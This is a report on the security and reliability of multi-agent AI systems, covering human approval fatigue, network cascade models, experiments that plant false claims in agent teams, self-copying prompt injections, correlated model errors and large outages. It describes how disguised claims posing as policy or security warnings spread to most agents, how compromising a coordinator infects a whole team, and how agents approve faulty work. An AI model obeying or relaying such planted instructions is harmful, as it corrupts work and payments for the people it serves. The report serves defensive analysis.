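When a policy is too strict for a legitimate task, the system usually asks the user for approval. Suppose the office agent asks an employee for approval 60 times a day and one request in 5,000 is malicious. The employee will see a malicious request about once every 83 working days. After approving thousands of harmless requests, the employee is likely to click "yes" out of habit. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this problem, and Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was tired from travelling.

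Asking for approval less often should help. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of risk. The agent could read ordinary internal data without asking. Moving a file to a shared folder would need a quick confirmation if untrusted data had influenced the action. Sending external email or money would need approval from more than one check. Rittenhouse and Johnson likewise reserve human review for high-impact actions, and require it even when the system is confident. The approval screen should also show the actual recipient and file that the tool will use, because an attack may cause the model to describe them misleadingly.

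Even careful approval by a person protects only against what that person can recognise. An employee can spot and stop an agent's attempt to send the customer list to an unknown address, but may not notice that two digits have changed in a supplier's bank account number.

### How widely companies use these designs

McKerchar wrote in an SC Media article, online by May 2026, that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the two-model design. His examples included Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI. That may have changed since, but COBRA, from October 2026, is still a research design with only benchmark results.

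CaMeL requires developers to rebuild an agent around its planner and interpreter. Progent and FORGE should be easier to adopt because they can work with existing agents, but agents complete fewer tasks with Progent, which would put off many companies. McKerchar has seen trial projects fail because the limits left the agent unable to do anything useful.

Sandboxes are much more common. Most agent software includes one, but users often have to switch it on, as in Claude Code and OpenClaw. The weaknesses NVIDIA found suggest that many companies have not yet applied even long-established controls, such as restricting who can use a system and where it can send data.

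Companies may also feel little urgency. McKerchar said the best-known prompt injections were mostly research demonstrations and that no company had yet had a large, widely understood disaster. But attackers are showing more interest. He cited a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

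## How one failure causes others in a connected system

Limits on one agent reduce the damage it can do directly, but other components may still fail because of it. The office agent, the payment agent and the agent that restarts servers pass work to one another, and all three need working servers and a language model. Network scientists treat such a system as a set of *nodes*, here agents or servers, with links between them. They have modelled four ways a failure at one node can cause failures at others: overload, thresholds, mutual dependence and contagion. They designed most of these models for power grids, computer viruses or the spread of opinions, so an AI system may not meet every assumption.

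### Overload

Suppose three servers run a company's agents. Each carries 60 units of work and can handle 80. If one fails, the other two split its work and carry 90 units each, so they fail too. The three servers had 60 units of spare capacity in total, but the first failure removed 80 units of capacity without reducing the work.

When one of $n$ equally loaded servers fails, the load on each of the others rises by a fraction $1/(n-1)$. Three servers therefore need 50% spare capacity to survive one failure, while eleven need only 10%.

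Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, studied networks in which the load is uneven. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load $L_j$ is the number of these paths that pass through it. Its capacity is

$$C_j=(1+\alpha)L_j$$

where $\alpha$ is the spare capacity as a share of the normal load. When a node fails, traffic takes other paths. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails as well, and the paths change again.

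Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. With 20% spare capacity, removing the most heavily loaded node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others, while removing a random node usually did little damage. In networks where every node had three links, neither kind of removal caused a cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity. On a map of the power grid in the western United States, removing one heavily loaded node left less than half of the grid connected, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. The model assumes that load follows the shortest paths, which real electricity does not, so this result is better evidence about concentrated load than about that particular grid.

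The next failure may also be far from the first. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the same model to failing links and shows that overloads can occur far from the original fault. An operator who watches only the neighbours of a failed component could miss these overloads.

In AI systems, the closest parallel is a surge of requests to a language model. If one provider's service fails, agents may automatically send their requests to another and retry any that fail. If each agent makes up to three attempts, 100 requests can become 300 just as capacity falls. Unlike the servers in the example, an overloaded server does not have to crash. If the two remaining servers each turned away 10 units, they could still complete 160 of the 180.

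### Thresholds

Some components change their behaviour only when enough of their neighbours have done so. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) describes a network in which each node has $k$ neighbours and a threshold $\phi$. A node switches from "off" to "on" if at least a share $\phi$ of its neighbours are on, and it never switches back. "On" could mean that a person has bought a new product, that a machine has failed or that an agent has accepted a false claim.

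Suppose an agent accepts a claim about a supplier if at least 18% of the agents it hears from repeat it. If it hears from five agents, one mistaken agent is enough, because one in five is 20%. If it hears from six, one is only 17%, so it takes two. Watts calls a node *vulnerable* if a single neighbour can switch it, which requires

$$\phi\le\frac{1}{k}$$

In a large random network, one mistaken agent can start a very large cascade only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected group that covers a substantial part of the network. Once the claim spreads through this group, other nodes may have several mistaken neighbours and switch too. In Watts's simulations of 10,000 nodes, cascades that got this far typically reached almost every node connected to the rest of the network.

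Adding links can help or hinder such a cascade. If nodes average less than one link each, the network is split into small pieces, so nothing spreads far. When nodes have many links, most adopt an error only if several neighbours have it, so a single error usually stops at once. At a threshold of 18%, very large cascades occurred when nodes had between about one and six links on average.

Near the upper end of this range, a dangerous network can look safe. With an average of 6.14 links, only one of 1,000 random trials produced a very large cascade, but it spread through the whole network. Someone who ran 500 trials would probably have seen only small failures. Networks above the range are not reliably safe either. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports that simulated networks of 10,000 nodes also had very large cascades well outside the range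 predicted by Watts's theory, because the theory assumes an infinite network.

This model fits agents that vote or defer to a majority. Watts found that networks became less stable when thresholds varied more around the same average, which suggests that a few credulous agents could make a whole group easier to mislead. But the model assumes that nodes never switch back, which is too pessimistic for agents that can check a claim against an outside source.

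### Mutual dependence

An agent that restarts a company's servers may run on one of them. If that server fails, the agent stops working, and any other server that then needs a restart stays down.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station powers one computer, which controls that station. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main group in its own network.

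Suppose a storm disables some of the power stations. Their computers lose power, which cuts other computers off from the main group. Those computers stop working too, so the stations they control shut down. This may isolate more stations, and the process continues until nothing else fails.

Let $a$ be the average number of links per node, $p$ the share of nodes that survive the initial damage and $P$ the share still working at the end. For randomly linked networks, Buldyrev and colleagues' equations reduce to

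$$P=p\,(1-e^{-aP})\ \text{ for one network},\qquad P=p\,(1-e^{-aP})^2\ \text{ for an interdependent pair}$$

The term $e^{-aP}$ is the probability that a node has no link to the surviving group. Both nodes in a pair need such a link, each in its own network, so the formula squares the probability of having one.

With four links per node, an initial loss of 30% leaves 65% of a single network working, compared with 56% of a pair of networks that depend on each other. The pair collapses abruptly at a loss of about 39%, so a loss of 40% leaves none of it working, while 53% of the single network still works. In simulations near that point, some networks survived while others with the same expected damage failed completely.

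Well-connected nodes, or hubs, can also lose their advantage. A single network with a few hubs resists random failures well, but in an interdependent pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network. The model probably overstates the danger for most companies because it gives no node a backup, such as a technician who could break the loop by restarting servers by hand.

### Contagion

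False information and prompt injections can spread between agents through messages, much as a virus spreads between computers. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008) shows when a computer virus keeps spreading and when it dies out. The same reasoning applies to errors if agents pass them on and correct them at roughly constant rates.

At each step, suppose an agent that holds an error passes it to each of its contacts with probability $\beta$, and someone or something corrects the agent with probability $\delta$. Let $x_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds the error at step $t$. The connection matrix $A$ is a table in which $A_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ receives messages from agent $j$, and 0 otherwise. While few agents hold the error, it rarely reaches the same agent from two contacts at once, so

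$$x_i(t+1)\approx(1-\delta)\,x_i(t)+\beta\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

The first term covers errors that escape correction, and the second covers errors that arrive from contacts.

Whether the error grows depends on the *largest eigenvalue* of $A$, written $\rho$, which is roughly the effective number of contacts per agent. Suppose each agent has a number, and we replace it with the sum of its contacts' numbers. For some starting numbers, this multiplies every agent's number by the same factor, and $\rho$ is the largest such factor.

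If a hub is in two-way contact with four workers, we can assign 2 to the hub and 1 to each worker. The sum of the contacts' numbers is 4 for the hub and 2 for each worker, double the assigned number in each case, so $\rho$ is 2. If five agents are all in contact with one another, we can assign 1 to each. Each agent's four contacts add up to 4, so $\rho$ is 4. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that $\rho$ can never exceed the largest number of contacts that any node has.

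When the error follows this pattern, each step multiplies every $x_i$ by $1-\delta+\beta\rho$. The error therefore grows at first if $\beta\rho$ is greater than $\delta$, or

$$\frac{\beta\rho}{\delta}>1$$

The table applies this condition to five agents with a correction rate of 0.2. The values of $\beta$ and $\delta$ are illustrative, and realistic values for a given multi-agent system can come only from experiments.

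| Connections between five agents | $\rho$ | Ratio when $\beta$ = 0.3 | Ratio when $\beta$ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connected to all | 4 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Hub with four workers, two-way | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Chain, two-way | 1.73 | 2.6 | 0.35 |
| Loop, one-way | 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Chain, one-way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When all the agents are connected to each other and $\beta$ is 0.3, the expected number of mistaken agents initially doubles at each step, compared with 40% growth for the hub. The hub and the two-way chain both have four links, but Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues point out in *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* that the hub is more vulnerable because its $\rho$ is higher.

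Now suppose each agent checks incoming claims against the company's records, which cuts $\beta$ to 0.04. When everyone is connected, the ratio falls from 6 to 0.8 and errors tend to die out, but slowly. The expected number of mistaken agents falls by only 4% per step, so it takes about 17 steps to halve. Faster correction alone would not have been enough, because with $\beta$ at 0.3 the ratio would still be 1.2 even if every mistaken agent were corrected after one step.

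How the agents are connected matters more as the system grows. With 50 agents all connected to one another, $\rho$ is 49, so $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.004 for errors to die out. With a hub and 49 workers, $\rho$ is only 7, so $\beta$ could be as high as 0.028.

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested the condition by simulating viruses on six networks, including one of 33,696 Enron email addresses. Infections died out when the ratio was below 1 and persisted when it was above 1. Prakash and colleagues extended the result to more than 25 models of spread, including ones in which nodes become immune. These tests support the mathematics, but they don't show that agents behave like infected computers. An agent that receives the same false claim from three others may be much more likely to accept it than three independent chances of infection would imply. In that case, a threshold model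 would fit better.

*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares contagion models with threshold models and finds that a higher average number of contacts makes contagion easier but threshold cascades harder. Extra connections are therefore risky among agents that believe any single message, but may protect agents that wait for enough others to agree.

### What the growth condition misses

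The one-way chain shows that a ratio of 0 does not make a system safe. In a chain of five agents, each agent passes its output to the next. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié explain in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that multiplying the connection matrix by itself counts the paths of each length through the network. The longest path here has four links, so the fifth power of the matrix contains only zeros, and $\rho$ must be 0.

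But an error can still travel the whole chain. With $\beta$ at 0.3 and $\delta$ at 0.2, a mistaken agent has about a 68% chance of passing the error on before it is corrected. An error at the first agent therefore has at least a $0.68^4$ chance of reaching the last, or more than one in five. If nobody corrects anything, the error will eventually reach the last agent. An eigenvalue of 0 means only that the error cannot return to an earlier agent and keep circulating. If the last agent writes its results to a memory that the first one reads, the chain becomes a loop, $\rho$ rises to 1, and the ratio rises to 1.5.

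Chakrabarti and colleagues' proof covers only networks with two-way links. *Analysis of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic dynamics in networks via the non-backtracking matrix* (Masuda, Preciado and Ogura, 2019) covers one-way links and links of different strengths, and gives a minimum rate at which infections die out. But a company whose agents work in sequence may care more about whether an error reaches the payment agent than about whether it eventually dies out.

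A ratio above 1 does not guarantee a large outbreak either. Draief and colleagues considered nodes that can pass on an infection for one step and are then immune. In a ring where each node has two neighbours, $\rho$ is 2, so an infection that spreads to each neighbour with probability 0.9 is well above the threshold. But it can only move outwards in two directions, and it eventually stops in both. It reaches about 19 nodes on average, even in a ring of a million.

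The eigenvalue is also a poor measure of how far an error can reach. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe two tightly connected groups joined by a single node. Protecting that node lowers $\rho$ from 6.803 by only 0.0315, so an error would still grow quickly within its own group, but it could no longer reach the other group.

### When many systems share one dependency

Overload, thresholds, mutual dependence and contagion all spread failure through connections between parts of a system. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail because they share a weakness, such as reliance on the same model or provider, and no part has to cause another to fail.

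Suppose 100 companies each lose their AI service on 1% of days. If they use separate providers whose failures are independent, an average of one company loses service each day, and ten losing it on the same day would be extremely rare. If they all use the same provider, all 100 lose service together on three or four days a year. Each company sees the same reliability in both cases, so it could not detect the shared risk from its own records.

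Most real cases are somewhere in between. If the failures of any two of $n$ systems have a correlation of $r$, the share of systems that fail varies as much as it would with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent systems. With 100 systems and a correlation of only 0.1, this is about 9. Adding more systems of the same kind could never raise it above 10, but choosing systems with less in common could.

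A shared model can also make cascades more likely. If a false claim fools one agent, it will probably fool others that run on the same model, which raises $\beta$ on every link between them. Waiting for several agents to agree then gives much less protection, because copies of one model can make the same mistake independently and appear to confirm each other. A provider's failure can also overload its competitors. If three providers each carry 60 units of traffic and have capacity for 80, the three-server calculation applies to them too, and the backup provider a customer paid for may fail when it is needed.

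## Experiments on the spread of errors between AI agents

Whether an error keeps spreading through a group of agents depends on how often they pass it on and how often they drop it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated both rates by planting one false claim in small teams of agents and recording which agents accepted it.

### One false claim in six frameworks

The researchers built their teams with six frameworks, which are software packages for connecting agents. Each team had three or four agents in roles such as product manager, engineer and reviewer. In a chain, each agent builds on what earlier agents produced. In a star, a coordinator hands out work and collects the results. In a mesh, every agent reads every message.

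The planted claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers put it in the standing instructions of the first agent to act. They counted another agent as accepting the claim if its output repeated or relied on the claim without rejecting it.

The claim reached every agent in five of the six frameworks and an average of 89.2% of agents in the sixth, LangChain. It moved through the chains one agent at a time, while in the meshes it reached every agent within three steps. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the claim.

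This result probably overstates how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because agents normally treat their standing instructions as authoritative. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues put false claims in a message instead. Plainly stated claims rarely affected the team's final result, except with MetaGPT on maths problems, where they did so in 46.7% of runs. Claims disguised as official policy or a security warning succeeded in 32% to 52% of runs with CrewAI and in 77% to 100% of runs in every other setting.

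### How fast errors spread and how rarely agents drop them

The researchers then looked for the transmission rate $\beta$ and correction rate $\delta$ that best reproduced how the disguised claims spread.

| Framework | Arrangement | Agents that accepted the claim planted in instructions | Final results affected by disguised claims | $\beta$ | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% | 96.1% | 0.985 | 0.002 |
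| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% | 94.4% | 0.593 | 0.000 |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 99.7% | 0.470 | 0.000 |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% | 42.2% | 0.220 | 0.020 |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% | 98.6% | 0.363 | 0.002 |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% | 99.7% | 0.270 | 0.010 |

The correction rates are very low. Even at CrewAI's rate of 0.02, an agent that had accepted the claim would need about 34 steps to have an even chance of dropping it, but these conversations lasted only a few steps.

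The exact values are uncertain. A separate fit for LangGraph gave a correction rate of 0.08 instead of zero, and one for AutoGen gave 0.10 instead of 0.002. Even at these higher rates, both systems would be far above the point at which errors start to grow. With four agents, the effective number of contacts is 1.73 in a star and 3 in a mesh, so transmission would be about nine times as strong as correction in LangGraph and eight times as strong in AutoGen.

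In both one-way chains, where the growth condition gives no warning, the planted claim still reached all or nearly all of the agents.

The model also fits the real attacks only roughly, with an average squared error of 0.029, or a typical miss of about 17 percentage points. The fit starts with every agent equally likely to hold the error, so it cannot test whether the starting point matters.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. In their test, agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of affected work when a correction came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. But this measure rises with delay almost by definition. It shows that a late correction leaves more work to redo, which matters in practice, but it doesn't show that the agents became more resistant to correction.

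### Does a central coordinator contain errors or spread them?

The researchers also tested whether it matters where the claim starts in the two star frameworks. The infection rate was 100% in both when they planted the claim at the coordinator, but only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when they planted it at a worker. If this rate is the share of agents that accepted the claim, as elsewhere in the paper, one worker out of four would already make it 25%. The lower figures suggest that the worker often did not repeat the claim at all, so the coordinator may be only part of the reason the claim spread so little.

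In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems. They either rewrote the agent's role so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors directly into its messages. The systems, which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, wrote code, solved maths problems, translated sentences and judged texts.

Performance fell by 5.5% in systems with a higher-level agent over the others, 10.5% in systems where agents talked as equals and 23.7% in chains. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for systems with a higher-level agent, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors, without explaining why these differ from the 5.5% figure. The three arrangements ranked in the same order for both models and both kinds of error.

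In the systems with a higher-level agent, however, the faulty agent was always a worker. In a smaller test on two other systems, Huang and colleagues compared a faulty worker with a faulty agent that assigned the work. The code-writing score was lower when the assigning agent was faulty, at 25.3 compared with 29.3 in Camel and 22.0 compared with 26.8 in MetaGPT.

A third study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), let errors arise naturally. It tested five designs on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It reports that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work. These factors do not measure increases in the number of wrong answers.

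| Design | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Reported "error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and direct contact | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The amplification factor estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents generate. It can't be a ratio of failure rates, because a single agent already fails 53% of tasks and no design could fail 17 times as often. The ratio in the third column is calculated from the average completion rates, and the paper gives a slightly higher range for it, about 1.1 to 1.3. The paper's statistical analysis found no significant effect of error amplification on performance after accounting for other properties of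 the designs.

The result for independent agents is not evidence of contagion either, because those agents never communicated. The software joined their answers together without comparing them, so their mistakes ended up in the final result.

A coordinator seemed to catch some mistakes. Contradictions occurred in 9.1% of cases with a coordinator and in 12.3% to 18.7% with a single agent. But the coordinated system's overall completion rate was no better than a single agent's, and it used nearly four times as much text.

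The three studies' results are consistent if a coordinator can stop workers' errors but spreads its own. Huang and colleagues mostly tested faulty workers, and Kim, Gu and colleagues tested coordinators that nobody had deliberately corrupted. Both studies found that a coordinator helped contain errors. When Xie and colleagues corrupted the coordinator, the error reached every agent.

A central coordinator can therefore protect well against random errors but poorly against an attacker who can choose a target. Xie and colleagues' infection rates for LangGraph would average about 32% if an error were equally likely to start at any of its four agents, but the rate would be 100% if an attacker reached the coordinator.

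A star arrangement contains errors only if the coordinator checks what it receives. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star, but disguised claims affected 42% of CrewAI's final results and almost all of LangGraph's. Xie and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from differences in how the frameworks coordinate and route work, but they did not isolate the cause.

### Failures that nobody planted

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues studied failures in teams of agents doing ordinary work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that their classification, MAST, covers 1,642 records of agents' work from seven frameworks and has 14 types of failure in three groups. According to *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), the first group contains failures of system design, such as an agent departing from its assigned role or a team having no rule for when to stop. The second contains failures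 of coordination, such as an agent ignoring another's input. The third contains failures of verification, including missing or incorrect checks.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples of how coordination and checking affect the spread of errors. In one, agents criticised each other's answers until they abandoned a correct minority view. In the other, a chain of agents produced a confident probability, although the later agents had not checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Adding discussion would not have fixed both problems, because the first team needed more independence between agents and the second needed more scrutiny of the evidence.

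Faulty checks seem especially harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents. With Gemini-3-Flash, an agent approved an incorrect result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Wrong approvals may cause failures, but difficult tasks could also make both more likely.

Attacks and ordinary mistakes can cause the same failure in a team of agents, so someone who sees only that failure cannot tell whether there was an attacker. *LumiMAS* (2025) links prompt injection, poisoned memory and invented facts to the same MAST failure, in which agents drift away from their task.

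According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an early version of the study found that clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to fix these problems. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as saying that better models would not be enough either, because a team of capable members can still fail if it is badly organised. This was a judgement made in 2025, not a measured limit on later models.

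MAST is more useful as a list of failures to check for than as a measure of risk. *Maat* (2026) leaves out the frequencies of individual failures because they changed between versions of the MAST study. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents shared a coordinator and a workspace. Some failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records, as agents from different companies might.

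### Checking messages between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that checks messages between agents without changing the agents or their connections. Suppose the office agent tells the payment agent that an invoice is for €4,200, that it is due on Friday and that the supplier has a new bank account.

The defence first uses a language model to split the message into three claims. A smaller model then compares each claim with those the system has already confirmed. If the confirmed claims include the amount and the supplier's old account, the amount passes, but the new account contradicts the old one. The defence holds back the whole message and returns it to the office agent to rewrite, along with the conflicting record. If the office agent keeps repeating the contradiction, the defence eventually removes that claim and sends the rest.

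The due date neither follows from the confirmed claims nor contradicts them. The setting determines what happens to such a claim. *Speed* passes it on with a warning and does not treat it as confirmed. *Balanced* looks it up if it comes from an influential agent, such as a coordinator. *Strict* looks up every uncertain claim.

Xie and colleagues compared these settings with three alternatives. In the first, each agent reviewed its own output before sending it. The second, AGrail, checked whole messages for safety, and the third restricted which agent could act next. The table averages the results over three frameworks and over both plain and disguised claims.

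| Defence | Results without the false claim | Results without it that were also usable | Tokens per usable, uninfected result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check themselves | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 s |
| Limits on who acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 s |

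AGrail and the limits on which agent acts next kept out many false claims, but usually by preventing the agents from finishing their work. A test that counted only uninfected results would not have shown that the work was unfinished.

The 32% for self-checking also combines very different rates for plain and disguised claims. Agents that checked themselves produced uninfected results in about 85% of runs with plain claims, which rarely succeed anyway, but in only 6% of runs with disguised ones. Against disguised claims, Speed kept about 86% of results uninfected and Strict about 93%.

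Detecting a false claim helped very little unless the defence also acted on it. When Xie and colleagues removed the steps that block and return messages, only 3.1% of results stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The system still used nearly five times as many tokens as it did with no defence. Removing the step that splits messages into claims left 40% of results clean. The researchers treat this figure as unstable because its standard deviation is 49 points, but any set of yes-or-no results with a 40% success rate has a standard deviation of about that size.

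The three settings used an average of 1.7 to 4.5 times as many tokens as self-checking, but these averages cover only runs that ended in a usable, uninfected result. If failed runs use about as many tokens as successful ones, self-checking would need about 40,000 tokens for each good result and Speed about 24,000, because so many self-checking runs fail. Balanced did nearly as well as Strict with about half the tokens, which supports concentrating checks on influential agents.

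Slowing the spread of errors may not be enough for teams that work together for a long time. In LangGraph, Strict cut the fitted transmission rate from 0.42 to 0.04 and the share of agents infected at the end from 80% to 4%. But the fitted correction rate was zero, so the number of infected agents would still grow by about 7% per step and double in ten steps. That correction rate may be wrong because it was estimated from few infected agents.

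The defence can recognise an error only by comparing it with reliable information. Speed succeeds without looking anything up, which suggests that many planted claims contradicted information the system had already confirmed, perhaps in the task itself. Xie and colleagues built their own knowledge base for look-ups, but a real company's records may be incomplete, and a supplier's genuine change of bank would also register as a contradiction.

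An appendix reports a test of the small comparison model on claims labelled by people. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only 52 claims. If that is the size of the set, the model wrongly accepted one of 44 unsupported claims but recognised only four of eight supported ones. The model therefore erred mostly on the side of caution, which leaves more claims to look up. The test is too small to establish either rate precisely.

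The experiments used small teams of agents, and the paper does not name the language model behind them. Attackers planted one claim per run and did not adapt to the defence. Since adaptive attacks broke many other defences, the 94% is not a reliable measure of protection against an attacker who knows how the messages are checked.

Huang and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, telling every agent to challenge doubtful messages and adding an inspector to correct messages in transit. In one coding system, a faulty agent lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0. Having a language model review messages worked much better here than self-checking did against disguised claims. One likely reason is that other agents did the reviewing. Another is that a reviewer can find a bug by examining the program itself, while a false company policy may look reasonable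 to a reviewer who doesn't have the company's records.

Even in code review, reassuring words could mislead agents. Huang and colleagues describe agents that found a bug but accepted the same faulty code once it included a comment saying the bug had been fixed. Obvious errors sometimes did less harm than subtle ones. Occasionally they even improved the result, because they prompted another agent to ask for a correction that also fixed an older mistake.

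### Instructions that copy themselves

A prompt injection can also tell an agent to copy the injected instruction into its own messages or memory. Other agents that read them may then copy the instruction too.

Huang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of this danger. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues showed that malicious behaviour can spread through agents' conversations and stored memories. According to its title, a single image can jailbreak a million agents "exponentially fast". Yu and colleagues used a single message from one agent to jailbreak every agent in its group.

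A group's large size offers little protection when an instruction spreads exponentially. If the number of affected agents doubled each round, an instruction could spread from one agent to a million in 20 rounds. Growth slows once most of the agents being contacted already have the instruction, and real agents may contact too few others to sustain the growth.

Agents can spread a text without believing it. To calibrate their model, Xie and colleagues put a meaningless random codeword into groups of five agents and counted how many repeated it within five rounds. In a chain, 92% of the agents repeated it, compared with 98% in a fully connected group and 100% in a star. This measures copying rather than obedience, but copying is how a self-copying instruction reaches the next agent. An agent that quotes a suspicious message in a report could pass it on while refusing to follow it.

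### Different models make the same mistakes

Giving each agent a different model protects against shared weaknesses only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different models are by comparing answers from 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another.

When two models both got a question wrong in the first set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices would have matched 33% of the time. In the second set, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. Replacing a weak checker with a stronger one may therefore reduce the number of mistakes while making the remaining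 ones harder to notice.

Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But these cases were exceptional. The answer key was right for most of the questions that every model got wrong.

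Voting among models corrects fewer errors when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on Colombian law and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote provides no way to identify which one. The vote's lower accuracy is due partly to correlated errors and partly to giving weaker models the same weight as the best one.

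Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar problem when one model grades another. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself. A reviewer in a team of agents can approve a false claim for the same reason.

In a simulation, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, which is roughly the share expected if only five or six employers had ranked applicants independently at random. Some applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so some of this agreement may have been correct.

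Mixing models can also make a team perform worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on a web research task. Teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while those without one scored 2 points higher. A company checking a supplier's bank details independently may do better to look them up in its own records than to ask another model, as long as an agent did not write those records.

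## Incidents in which failures spread

Real incidents have involved far more agents and computers than the experiments on small teams, but most of the evidence comes from organisations explaining their own mistakes. Three large outages, at CrowdStrike, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, involved little or no AI but are a useful comparison for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when unwanted behaviour spread among OpenAI's agents.

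### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs a program called a sensor on its customers' computers. The company regularly updates the sensors with small files that list which signs of attack to look for. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike apologised in its *Executive Summary* (2024).

The Hacker News (2024) traces the fault to a new type of rule, which CrowdStrike had added to detect new attacks on the channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. The software that checked new files before release expected 21 inputs, but the part of the sensor that applied the rules received fewer. When a rule needed a missing input, the sensor read past the end of its list of inputs. According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis*, this crashed the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Unlike an error in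 an ordinary program, which usually stops only that program, a kernel error stops the whole computer.

SecurityWeek lists three faults that led to the crash: the inputs didn't match, the sensor read past the end of its list, and a test was missing. If the sensor had checked that an input existed before reading it, it could have skipped the faulty rule and kept running. Releasing the file gradually would also have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of the computers that crashed, and had noticed the problem before going further, about 80,000 would have failed instead of more than 8 million.

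CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file the same day, which protected computers that had not yet loaded it. But TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes machines stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting, and staff had to repair many of these one at a time. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that on 29 July, ten days later, about 99% as many Windows sensors were online as before the update.

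This was a common-cause failure, and AI played no part in the fault. The computers crashed because they had the same defect and received the same file, not because one crashed another. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, Linux and macOS computers did not use the file and kept working, so a company with a mixture of systems would have lost only some of its computers.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

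Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and software services, including DynamoDB, a database that other AWS services also use. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. InfoQ (2025) reports that a hidden defect in the software that automatically manages DynamoDB's addresses left programs unable to find the database in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region.

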